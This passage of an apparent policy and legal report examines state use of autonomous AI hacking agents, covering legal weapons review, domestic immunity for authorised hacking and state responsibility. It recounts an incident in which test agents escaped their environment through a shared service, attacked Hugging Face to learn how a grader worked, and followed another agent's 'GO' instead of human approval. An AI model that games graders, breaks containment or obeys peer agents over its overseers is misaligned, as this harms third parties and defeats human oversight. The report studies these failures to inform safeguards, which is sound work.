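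Investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The two explanations are compatible. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Other AI agents did most of that analysis, working from messages and written reasoning, so the numbers are approximate.

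The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

Both kinds of limit failed, and many agents recognised that they were breaking their instructions. One noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued because the attack might produce a solution. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

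In one exchange, an agent stopped because its instructions covered the test software but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved anything and the second agent had no more authority than the first.

The test environment failed to contain the agents because OpenAI had left them access to one shared service, which they needed to install software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not begin the investigation that uncovered the attack until 19 July, six days after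 Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### What carries over to a state operation

The agents exceeded the rules of a test rather than an official authorisation, because no official had approved an operation against Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were also pursuing a test score, which a real operation would not have.

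OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. A military command could use similar safeguards, although it would have to remove any that stopped the agent from hacking its target. Suppose one agent in 50 would attack the wrong system without the safeguards and one in 5,000 with them. Among 20,000 agents, the number would fall from 400 to four, but even one agent can give the others access by sharing what it finds, as one did with the Hugging Face credentials.

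An agent used for state hacking can still face an impossible task, because the owner of a target may fix the flaw named in the package or move the server the night before the operation. The agent should then stop and report that it can't do the job, and OpenAI is now training its models to do this. An agent that has learned to persist may instead look for another way, as the agent in the clinic case did when the server refused its connection.

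Containment would be harder for a state than it was for OpenAI, which was trying to keep its agents off the internet altogether. A hacking agent must reach foreign computers to do its work. The command running it could send all its traffic through a gateway that allows only listed addresses, but the gateway would not restrain an agent already running on a machine inside the foreign network. A model able to break into a defended target may also be able to find a flaw in the gateway.

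Stopping agents quickly is difficult too. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each agent took 120 actions an hour, 700 agents would take 42,000 actions in that half hour. A command that runs many agents should probably pause them first and investigate afterwards.

The victim may also be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI explained what had happened, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. A foreign government that found an American military agent in a power company's network would have much less reason to accept such an explanation,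 especially if the agent had been sent to attack another target.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that agents that go off course during a real operation could also interfere with other American operations. It discusses an August 2026 presidential memorandum that sets up a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The article recommends stricter reporting to Congress whenever an AI operation under the programme exceeds its limits.

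### Copying and choosing new means

Stuxnet and NotPetya spread beyond their targets by copying themselves, but each copy did only what it was programmed to do. OpenAI's agents, which did not copy themselves, exceeded their limits while pursuing the goal they had been given, because they chose a method that their instructions prohibited.

This changes what an official has to check. An older tool's methods were fixed before the official signed the package, so the official could concentrate on its targets and effects. An agent can still choose its methods after the official has signed. A lock like the one in Gauss could have kept the agent in the clinic case from running its disabling program on any machine except the group's server. But the clinic would still have lost its records, because the agent caused that harm by changing settings on the way.

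The package therefore has to limit methods as well. A list of permitted methods is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can foresee every method. OpenAI's instructions permitted only one flaw per task, but the agents circumvented them, so software that the agent cannot change has to enforce the list.

ECHOTRIBBLE's agents could exceed their scope by copying themselves and by choosing new methods. Any limit on the number of copies would have to remain intact each time an agent was rebuilt. In an air-gapped network, no gateway could block an unapproved method. The Army could give the agents a fixed set of tools and prevent them from writing new ones, but that would remove much of the reason for using agents.

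## Legal review of tools that keep changing

Giving an agent a fixed set of tools would also help the lawyers who have to examine it before anyone uses it. In a legal review, a lawyer decides whether armed forces could lawfully use a weapon or cyber capability at all, while the lawyer who reads an operations package advises only on one operation against one target. A rifle can pass review once and stay in service for decades, but an agent may get a new model within months and can write new code during an operation.

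### What the reviewer checks

The US Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), an instruction that binds all its personnel, sets out what a reviewer must consider. The reviewer first looks for a specific rule that prohibits or restricts the tool. The law of war has such rules for poison and blinding lasers, for example, but no treaty bans hacking tools as such. If there is no specific ban, two questions remain:

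- Is the tool calculated to cause unnecessary suffering or injury?
- Can its users direct it against a specific military objective? If they can't, would it by its nature harm military and civilian objects without distinction?

The question about suffering rarely matters for software that only damages data, though it could matter for a program that controls pacemakers. Most reviews of cyber tools therefore probably depend on whether users can direct the tool at specific targets. NotPetya would be hard to defend on this point because it had no known check on who owned the computers it spread to. Stuxnet also spread widely, but its main sabotage routine ran only on particular equipment, so a reviewer might have approved it.

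The reviewer works from a file that describes the tool, how its users guide it, its intended use and its reasonably expected effects, along with any test results. The unit that uses the tool must consider the legal problems of a given operation when it analyses the target. The instruction does not require the reviewer to do so.

The agent in the clinic case would probably have passed legal review. The command could direct it at one server, nobody meant it to hurt people, and no treaty prohibited it. The harm came from the route. The lawyer who read the package was responsible for reviewing that, but nobody knew the route at that stage either.

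### Where the duty comes from

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Means are the tools, and methods are the ways of using them. An agent can devise methods that its developers never considered. On a strict reading, a state would have to review each new method before the agent used it, which would be impossible during a fast operation.

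The United States has not ratified the protocol. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is an unofficial work in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under its rule 110, every state, whether or not it has joined the protocol, must ensure that the cyber means it acquires or uses comply with the law of war that binds it. Parties to the protocol must also carry out the Article 36 review. Some lawyers think that states outside the protocol have a duty to review too. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* quotes William Boothby, who finds evidence of an implied duty in what certain states did before the protocol existed.

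American reviews are based on Defense Department policy. Directive 5000.01, which governs how the department buys equipment, requires an authorised lawyer to review the intended acquisition of any weapon or weapon system. Davis writes in *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* that the department's Law of War Manual applies this policy to weapons that use cyber capabilities, but adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon. The manual essentially leaves the military departments to decide which cyber capabilities need a review.

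The manual's cyber chapter dates from 2015. The department revised the manual in July 2023 but changed nothing of substance in that chapter and did not even update its citations, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The guidance is therefore older than the agents lawyers now have to review.

### Cyber tools that are not weapons

The Air Force defines a weapon as a device designed to kill, injure or disable people, or to destroy, damage or disable property. In the same instruction, it says that cyber capabilities are neither weapons nor non-lethal weapons, although software that disables a server seems to fit the definition. Davis explains that the main purpose of cyber capabilities is to have a reliable effect on an adversary's information or networks, not to injure people or permanently damage equipment.

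Cyber tools are also difficult to classify as weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations* (2015) quotes an earlier Pentagon report that found no international consensus on what a "cyber weapon" is, and noted that most of the technology also has peaceful uses. The chapter adds that an operation with only temporary or reversible effects, such as a brief disruption of internet services, is generally not an "attack" under the law of war. A program that can cause only such effects is therefore hard to call a weapon.

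The Air Force reviews cyber capabilities anyway, and asks the same questions as it does for weapons. Its definition covers any program or script intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's information or systems. The definition does not mention copying information, so a tool built only for surveillance apparently needs no review under this instruction. It also excludes programs "solely intended to provide access" to a target.

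Under *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), the US Army treats some cyber capabilities as cyber weapons and reviews them along with other weapons, even if it buys them off the shelf. ECHOTRIBBLE is an Army programme, and the Army would struggle to argue that an agent built to disable targets permanently is not a cyber weapon.

The Air Force's exception for access tools could leave part of an agent without legal review. Suppose a unit splits the agent in the clinic case into two programs, one that finds a way in and one that disables the server. The unit could argue that only the second needs a review, even though the first would break into the hosting company and take the clinic's records offline.

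### What Congress hears about reviews

Section 396 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which became law in December 2017, requires the Secretary of Defense to send the defence committees two kinds of written notice:

- every quarter, for any "cyber capability that is intended for use as a weapon", the aggregated results of all reviews of its legality under international law that a military department has carried out under Directive 5000.01;
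- within 48 hours of its use as a weapon, notice of the use of any cyber capability that a military department has approved for such use under international law.

The section exempts covert action, and it exempts training exercises if every country where the intended effects will occur has consented. If details of a covered capability leak, the Secretary must tell the committees immediately, as far as practicable.

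Section 396 requires the Secretary to report the results of reviews that Pentagon policy already requires, but it does not order any reviews itself. Because it doesn't define "weapon," the Air Force could argue that none of its cyber capabilities are weapons and that it has nothing to report. The better reading is that whether the section applies depends on how the military intends to use a capability, whatever a service calls it.

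The 48-hour rule has a gap that matters more for agents than for older tools. It covers capabilities that a military department has approved, so it might not require notice when an agent uses a destructive program it wrote during an operation. The department could close the gap by treating the program as part of the approved agent. The deadline also runs from the moment of use, so if an agent in an air-gapped network reports as little as possible, the deadline might pass before the command learns what the agent did.

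### Why one review is not enough for an agent

Lawyers reviewing an ordinary program can examine fixed code and a stated use. The code may still behave unexpectedly, because developers have to make assumptions about the network where it will run. But it changes only when someone changes it, and the lawyers can then ask to see it again.

An agent's behavior depends on several things that can change separately. A new version of its model may make different choices in the same situation. Its instructions change with every operation, so if they count as part of the tool, hardly any operation will use exactly the agent that the lawyers reviewed. Its safeguards matter too, as OpenAI found when it ran its models with ChatGPT's normal software, so lawyers would learn little about how dangerous the agent is by reviewing the model alone. The agent's choices also depend on what it finds in the target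 network, which its testers may never have seen.

The Air Force's definition, read literally, covers every new script that an agent writes to disrupt a target. If an agent wrote 200 such scripts in one night, lawyers would have to do 200 reviews. The instruction lets them finish a review late in rare cases, but still before anyone uses the tool in an operation. Human operators also write scripts as they go, but they write far fewer and can ask a lawyer about an unusual one.

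### A new model and a new tool

Suppose Air Force lawyers review a unit's agent in January. It has a model, a network scanner, a library of known flaws and a command that stops a service. In March the unit replaces the model with a newer version. In April it adds a tool that operates the management software used by hosting companies. The unit still intends only to stop services on approved servers.

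In 2011 the US Air Force told its lawyers to review any planned modification of a cyber capability on request. The 2018 instruction dropped this requirement for a "minor modification", a change that is necessary to deploy, employ, control or recover the capability and does not alter its intended effects. Davis notes that the instruction is under revision, so a newer version may treat these changes differently.

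| Change | New review under the 2018 wording? | What the change could do |
|---|---|---|
| The newer model | Probably not, if the unit needs it to keep the agent working | Affect any choice the agent makes |
| The tool for hosting software | Arguably not, if the unit needs it to reach targets | Let the agent alter machines that strangers share |
| A command that deletes files | Yes, because it adds an intended effect | Make the damage permanent |
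| New instructions for an operation | Probably not | Change how far the agent goes to reach its goal |

The condition about intended effects works for ordinary software, where an update that keeps the same purpose usually changes little of the behaviour, but it works badly for agents. The unit could reasonably argue that neither the March change nor the April change needs a new review. Yet together they could produce the clinic accident, because the new tool lets the agent change shared settings and the new model may be more likely to do so.

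Both changes should lead to a new review. The new tool gives the agent power over other people's machines, which directly affects whether its users can keep it aimed at a military target. The new model may behave like the old one, but nobody can know without testing it. Lawyers could start with the test results and repeat the full review only if the agent's behaviour had changed.

### Reviewing limits instead of code

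Lawyers could review a set of enforced limits on an agent rather than try to predict everything it might do. The limits might allow it to enter only listed machines, use only approved tools and stop only certain services. The unit could then update the model without a new review, as long as separate software still enforced the same limits. The lawyers would examine that software, which is much easier to understand than a model.

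A legal review can approve limits on what an agent may do, but software can enforce only the technical limits, not the legal ones. For example, it can block an address but can't determine whether stopping a service on a permitted machine would cut off a clinic. Limits narrow enough to rule this out might also leave the agent unable to do its job. And if the agent can break the software that enforces the limits, as OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, the approved limits won't constrain it.

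Tests can show how likely that is. Just Security proposes testing AI systems for the private hacking programme on realistic and highly secure cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents can attack without damaging real systems. The military could run the same tests.

Testers can run an agent many times on a range. If the agent leaves its limits in one run out of 5,000, they need about 15,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each run lasts an hour and 100 copies run at a time, this would take just over six days. Repeating the tests would be expensive but feasible, even if the model changes every month.

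A more serious objection is that the test range may not resemble the real network. Repeated runs on a test network without a hosting company, shared machines and a clinic would never produce the clinic accident. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because of what they believed a grader would check. Testers should therefore vary the networks and include outsiders' systems, but they will still miss some situations.

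### When to repeat a review, and who signs

A command could also list the events that require a repeat review: a new model, a new tool, a change to the enforced limits, a new type of target network, or any incident in which the agent exceeded its scope. Deciding which changes count is difficult, as it is under the autonomous weapons directive's rule on substantial changes. A rule that covered every change would stop self-rebuilding software like ECHOTRIBBLE's from working. Exempting small changes would tempt units to call every change small.

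Automatic retesting would solve part of this problem. Every change to the model, the tools or the standing instructions would trigger the same set of tests, and a lawyer would review the agent again if the results differed or if the agent could cause a new kind of effect. The lawyer should decide how large a difference requires another review before a commander is waiting for the agent. For versions that the agent builds itself, lawyers would have to review the process that builds them and the limits that every version must keep.

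Freezing the model would avoid repeat reviews, but a frozen agent keeps its known flaws. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, has announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. If security depends on frequent updates, lawyers can't assume the agent will stay the same after they review it.

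Just Security also proposes that senior officials certify that an AI system is fit for use and that political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. The government would notify several congressional committees of each decision and the reasons for it, including refusals. A named official who has to give reasons may be more willing to reject a poorly tested agent. But officials learn nothing about how an agent behaves by signing a certificate. The agent may also change within months, and the certificate would then be misleading unless it expired when the agent changed.

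### NSPM-11's testing rules and what governments have published

The testing rules in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, could help weapons reviewers, although the memorandum contains no rules on weapons reviews themselves. It requires agencies to test and evaluate AI systems for reliability, among other qualities. It also requires them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is partly meant to stop suppliers from disabling such systems, but it would also give the military the advance notice of model changes that its lawyers need.

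The memorandum set two deadlines for testing. By 3 September, White House officials and several agencies were to produce a plan for computing resources that included an AI test range for national security, if Congress provided the money. By 3 October, the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The methods also had to cover "sustainment", or keeping a system working after it enters service, so they could apply to updates.

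The officials had to submit the methods to the White House for review, but had to publish them only "where appropriate". As of early December there was no sign of a public version, and the methods may exist only in classified form. Even with good methods, lawyers would still have to judge the results, for example by deciding whether it is acceptable for a tool to stray once in 5,000 runs.

The government also has a separate programme for testing commercial models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director would not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A reviewer could learn little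 from a model's hacking score about whether a military agent built on it would stay on its target.

Completed legal reviews are harder to find than the rules for them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) states that no country has publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. The paper cites no source, and the absence of any such disclosure is hard to prove. The claim is plausible, because a useful review would describe how the tool works and what it is meant to attack, which governments have reason to keep secret. It covers only public disclosure, so governments may have reviewed such tools in secret, and the American defence committees may have received the results under section 396.

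## Legal immunity for authorised hacking

A legal review establishes whether armed forces may use a tool, but it does not protect the person who uses it. Breaking into a computer without the owner's consent is a crime in most countries, and government hackers would commit it daily without a legal exception. The United States, Britain and Australia have all granted immunities from criminal or civil liability for authorised hacking. Legislators wrote these laws with human operators in mind, and the laws differ on what happens when an operator's software enters a system nobody approved.

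### The crimes a state hacker would commit

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person who knowingly seeks unauthorised access to a computer can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is ten years for knowingly doing an unauthorised act that is meant to impair a computer or recklessly risks doing so. It rises to 14 if the act causes or risks serious damage, which includes "disruption of services relating to health" anywhere in the world. These offences apply even if the computer is abroad, as long as the hacker is in Britain.

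Australia's offences, in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (1995), carry similar penalties. The main American law is the *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon’s General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, points out that many military operations would meet its definitions of the crimes of taking information from a computer without authorisation and intentionally damaging one. The Act also covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications.

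An operator can't escape these laws by giving the work to an AI agent. In the more serious British offences, doing an act includes "causing an act to be done". In Australia, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it".

But most of these offences also require knowledge. In the clinic case, the operator knew that nobody had permission to enter the hacking group's server, but learned about the hosting company only after the agent had broken in. A British prosecutor could argue that launching the agent began a single series of acts that the operator knew to be unauthorised. The defence could reply that the operator knew nothing about the act that did the damage. A civil claim for negligence would avoid this dispute, because the clinic would only have to show that the operator had been careless.

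### The American exception

Under section 1030(f) of title 18, the hacking law does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement agencies of the United States, its states or their subdivisions, or by US intelligence agencies. An operation must therefore be lawfully authorised and also qualify by its type and by the agency carrying it out. Copying a hacking group's files is plainly an intelligence activity. Disabling its server is harder to classify, though an agency could call it "protective" if the group was attacking power companies.

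The exception lifts only the prohibitions in section 1030 and does not provide immunity from claims under other laws. In an older manual, the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section described authorised law enforcement and intelligence activities as excluded from section 1030's coverage. If that is correct, these activities are not offences under section 1030, and a victim could not sue under it.

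It also doesn't mention the armed forces. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the hacking law doesn't restrict them anyway. Congress passed it to protect government and bank computers from thieves and hackers, and gave no clear sign that it wanted to limit the President's power to direct military action. Later statutes confirm that the President can order cyber operations. Chesney agrees, and blames the omission on poor drafting by a Congress that had not anticipated military hacking.

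*Cyberspace*, a law student's comment (Picard, 2015), took the opposite view, arguing that by naming two kinds of agency, Congress implied that it was leaving out the rest. Picard relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Nardone* (1937), the court held that a ban on wiretapping by any "person" applied to federal agents, because Congress had made no exception for them. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, and the President's orders extended this to ships coming from them. A captain who followed those orders had to pay damages personally.

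Ney's reading is probably right, especially since 2018, when Congress expanded section 394, the statute on military cyber operations. But that section contains no express immunity, and Ney defended only "properly authorized military cyber operations abroad against foreign actors". If an agent departs from what was approved, its actions might not be properly authorised and might not stay abroad. Under *Little*, good faith does not always protect an officer whose action exceeds what the law allows.

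Picard notes that a member of the armed forces who works for an intelligence agency such as the NSA can rely on the written exception. A member who does the same work under purely military orders has to rely on Ney's interpretation.

### The British authorisation

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, can rely on section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* for legal immunity. The section exempts a person from liability under British criminal and civil law for an act abroad if an authorisation from the Secretary of State, a senior minister, covers it. Hacking a machine believed to be abroad counts as an act abroad, even if the operator is in Britain. The authorisation lasts six months unless the minister renews it. In an urgent case, a senior official can sign one that lasts about a week.

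The authorisation can cover a particular act, acts of a certain description, or all acts "undertaken in the course of an operation". IPCO, the office that inspects Britain's use of surveillance powers, said in its 2017 annual report that a minister can authorise a range of activities as well as a specific act. An AI agent's unplanned steps could easily fall within an authorisation for a whole operation, but not within one for a single act.

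Before signing, the minister must be satisfied that arrangements exist to limit the work to what is necessary and keep its likely consequences reasonable. It is hard to see how a minister could be satisfied of this if nobody had tested the agent's limits. But this duty falls on the minister, so an operator would probably keep the protection even if the minister had been wrong to sign.

Section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act* stops the two laws from conflicting. Since 2015, the hacking offences have not overridden any other legislation under which the conduct is "authorised or required". The section does not itself authorise hacking or give general immunity from civil claims. In Scotland, the authority can also come from a "rule of law", but in England and Wales it must come from legislation. That requirement could matter to a British military unit that acts alone, because the armed forces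 derive much of their authority from the Crown's ancient powers rather than from statute. Units that assist GCHQ count as part of it and can rely on section 7.

### The Australian immunity

Section 476.6 of the Australian code is broader. It protects a "staff member or agent" of three intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, from "any civil or criminal liability" for conduct if the person reasonably believes it is likely to cause a computer-related event outside Australia and is acting "in the proper performance of a function of the agency". Section 476.7 gives defence officials the same protection for activities that the Chief of the Defence Force has authorised, individually or as a class.

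Under section 476.6, a court would ask whether the operator was properly performing one of the agency's functions, without having to ask whether anyone authorised the particular step that did the harm. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, can certify facts relevant to the first question, and a court must accept those facts unless someone produces evidence against them.

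The section does not define "agent", but the word is very unlikely to include an AI agent. In the ordinary legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The section also protects agents from liability, and software has no liability because nobody can sue or imprison it.

The unlikely reading would achieve little, since it would protect the program rather than the operator who launched it. Operators on the agency's staff are already protected for launching and supervising the software, provided they were properly performing the agency's functions when they did so.

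### How the clauses compare

| Clause | What it protects | When protection ends | A step the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1030(f) | An activity of a law enforcement or intelligence agency | When the activity is no longer lawfully authorised | Covered if it is part of the authorised activity |
| United States, Ney's reading for the military | A military operation abroad | When the operation is no longer properly authorised | Covered if it is part of the authorised operation |
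| Britain, section 7 | A person who does an authorised act | When the authorisation ends, with some allowance for mistakes about location | Covered if the minister authorised the whole operation |
| Britain, section 10 | Conduct that other legislation authorises | When that legislation no longer authorises it | Depends on the other legislation |
| Australia, section 476.6 | A person, for the person's own conduct | When the person has no reasonable belief about location or is not properly performing a function | Probably covered if using the agent was proper |

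Suppose the operator in the clinic case works for US Cyber Command. If the authorised operation covers every route to the server, Ney's reading protects the operator. If it covers only what the package lists, the break-in at the hosting company falls outside the operation. The operator would still have a good defence to a criminal charge, because they never intended to enter the hosting company's machine.

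Whether a GCHQ operator's authorisation covers the detour through other people's machines depends on the minister's wording. An authorisation for the whole operation would cover it, unless the minister had added a condition against using such machines. An authorisation only to disable the server would not cover the detour.

An operator at the Australian Signals Directorate would have the best protection. The server was abroad, the operator believed it was, and disrupting a foreign hacking group is part of the agency's work. The hosting company's lawyers would have to argue that launching an agent without blocking its access to other machines was improper.

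The laws also differ if the hosting company's machine turns out to be in the operator's own country. Ney's argument was about operations abroad, so it would not clearly cover an American operator in that situation. The Australian immunity applies even if the event does not happen abroad, as long as the operator reasonably believed it would. However, if the conduct would otherwise be a computer offence and materially damages a computer in Australia, the head of the intelligence agency must notify the Inspector-General.

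Under British law, if an authorised operator interferes with property wrongly believed to be abroad, legal protection can continue until the end of the fifth working day after the day its true location becomes known. That period begins when the location "first appears to a member" of MI6 or GCHQ. An AI agent is not a member, so it could record a British address in its log without starting the period, and an operator who rarely read the log would stay protected for longer. The rule also relies on somebody having held a belief about where the property was, and nobody may have held one about a machine that the agent found by itself.

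### Prosecution in other countries

These immunities do not bind foreign prosecutors. The British one removes liability only "in the United Kingdom", and the Australian code cannot change the criminal law of the country where the hosting company operates, so prosecutors there could charge the operator under their own hacking law.

The United States has brought criminal charges against foreign state hackers since 2014, when it indicted five Chinese military officers for breaking into American companies. In October 2020 it charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The NotPetya victims in the indictment included a Pennsylvania health system whose hospitals lost access to patient records. The officers were presumably following orders, but the exemption in section 1030(f) did not protect them because it covers only American agencies. None of the six is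 known to have stood trial.

Other countries can also pursue Americans who hack for their government. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying they worked for the NSA. Officials have some immunity in foreign courts for official acts, but states disagree about whether it covers secret foreign operations on their territory. A hacker who stays at home is unlikely to face trial abroad, but an indictment can make foreign travel risky for the rest of their life.

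AI agents could make such cases harder to build. The 2020 indictment tied individual officers to particular tasks, such as writing parts of NotPetya. If an AI agent had done that work, prosecutors would have had fewer human acts to cite, though they could still have charged whoever launched the agent.

### What the clinic could claim

The clinic's owners may care more about compensation than prosecution. They could first try to sue the American government in their own country's courts. Under sovereign immunity, one state's courts generally do not judge another state's governmental acts. Many countries make an exception for injury or damage on their own territory, but courts disagree about how it applies to hacking from abroad. In 2017, an American appeals court dismissed a claim against Ethiopia over spyware on a computer in Maryland because part of the wrong took place outside the United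 States. In 2022, the High Court in London let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on the dissident's phones.

The owners would probably do no better in an American court. The federal government can be sued only where Congress has consented, and the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many wrongs by government employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so the owners would have to show that a person had been negligent, perhaps in launching it without a gateway. They would then meet the act's exceptions, which include:

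- claims "arising in a foreign country", which the Supreme Court held in 2004 to cover any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States;
- claims based on an employee's "discretionary function", meaning a choice that involves policy judgment;
- claims arising from combat activities in wartime.

The exception for injuries abroad would defeat the clinic's claim. A clinic in Ohio could avoid that exception but might still lose under the exception for discretionary decisions, since deciding how much freedom to give an agent looks like a policy judgment. The discretionary exception does not apply when an employee breaks a specific, mandatory rule. The government is therefore easier to sue if it has ordered operators to block access to unlisted machines than if it has left the matter to their judgment, which gives it a reason not to write strict rules.

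Suing the operator personally is also difficult. For most torts that government employees commit at work, American law makes the government the defendant instead of the employee. But this rule exempts suits under statutes that authorise action against individuals, and the hacking law may be one. It allows victims to sue violators, including for harm to medical care. Picard feared this personal liability, but it could arise only if a court rejected Ney's reading.

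In Britain, the government is normally liable for a wrong committed by an official only if the official could be sued. An authorisation that protects the operator therefore usually also protects the government. The Australian immunity covers people but does not mention the government, so a victim could argue that the government is still liable.

Congress lets the armed forces pay some foreigners for damage outside combat, but payment is at the military's discretion. The clinic would also have to know whom to ask, and it might never find out if the operation stayed secret. The clinic's government could raise the matter under international law, which has separate rules on when a state is responsible. Private contractors need their own legal protection. ComplexDiscovery reports that the August 2026 memorandum on private hacking requires compliance with section 1030 and does not waive it.

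### Whether immunity makes agents less safe

People who never pay for accidents have less reason to prevent them. Suppose a gateway that blocks unlisted machines adds $20,000 to each operation's cost. Without it, one operation in 50 causes an accident that costs outsiders $2 million, an average of $40,000 per operation. The gateway is worth buying, but a unit with full immunity saves $20,000 per operation by going without it.

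The law can also favour operators who know less about what their agent is doing. The criminal offences require knowledge, and an operator who watches an agent closely may see it enter a stranger's machine and would then have that knowledge if they let it continue. An operator who checks the screen once an hour may never have it. Immunity removes this risk for the careful operator, so narrowing it could make supervision worse.

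Defenders of broad immunity argue that discipline and oversight give officials enough reason to be careful. An officer who is immune from lawsuits can still lose a command, a security clearance or a career for carelessness. Personal liability would fall on junior operators who did not design the agent and could not pay for a clinic's losses, and it might make them refuse lawful operations. The British and Australian laws already give ministers and an inspector-general a part in controlling what the agencies do.

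The argument about junior operators is convincing, but the one about discipline is weaker when an agent makes the decision. Commanders can easily punish an operator who disobeyed an order, but nobody disobeyed one in the clinic case. The officials best placed to find fault also approved the agent, and they may not want to draw attention to its mistakes. Oversight works only if somebody outside the unit learns of the accident, and the Australian duty to notify would not apply to a clinic abroad.

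A better arrangement would protect operators only if they used the approved version of the agent with its limits switched on. This protection would apply even if the agent did something unexpected. A British minister could impose this condition today, because section 7 allows authorisations to carry conditions. The government should pay for the remaining accidents from the budget of the unit that ran the agent, so that the unit would no longer save money by leaving out the gateway.

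## Who is responsible for what an agent does

"Responsible" can mean three things. A state can be responsible to another state under international law, a commander or operator can be personally guilty of a crime, and superiors can blame an official for doing a job badly even if nobody committed a crime. An operator with full immunity at home may still have done something wrong, and the operator's government may still owe compensation abroad.

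| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What the accuser must show | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | The conduct was the state's and broke an international obligation | Ending the wrong and paying for the harm |
| Personal guilt | A commander or operator | A crime, committed with the required state of mind | Prison |
| Disciplinary or administrative blame | An official or a member of the armed forces | A failure to carry out a duty | A reprimand or loss of command |

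AI agents make personal guilt much harder to establish, but they barely change the state's responsibility.

### Why the state answers for an agent that exceeds its instructions

The main rules for states are in the same 2001 articles that govern countermeasures. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as binding custom. Their rules on attribution determine when conduct counts as the state's own. Australia and Brazil apply these rules to cyber operations in national statements collected by NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre in Estonia. Before a victim can apply them, it must establish who carried out the operation, which technical investigators also call attribution.

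Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles (2001) attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A military cyber command is a state organ. The Commission's official commentary (2007) describes organs as people, legal persons and public bodies, so an AI agent is a tool rather than an organ, and the command's use of it is the command's own conduct. In the clinic case, software rather than a person chose the route through the hosting company, but this does not affect attribution.

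Under Article 7, the official conduct of an organ remains the state's conduct "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The commentary cites the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that the state had given them. If a state is responsible for murder by its officers, it can hardly escape responsibility for what an AI agent does on an official job by arguing that the agent broke its instructions.

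The Spanish government explained in 1898 that without such a rule, victims would usually have "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. Someone hacked by a foreign AI agent is even less likely to see the instructions the agent was given.

The law lecturer Samuli Haataja applies these rules to autonomous software in an essay in Liivoja and Väljataga's collection *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). The software's actions count as the state's conduct if the official who used it appeared to act for the state, even if the software exceeded its limits. Haataja imagines an official who alters Stuxnet to disrupt a competitor of the official's family business. This might still count as the state's conduct if the program used infrastructure that the victim knew belonged to the state.

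The state can also be responsible without having intended any harm. According to the commentary, unless the obligation requires a certain state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Immunity under the state's own law is no defence either, because Article 3 makes domestic law irrelevant to whether an act is internationally wrongful.
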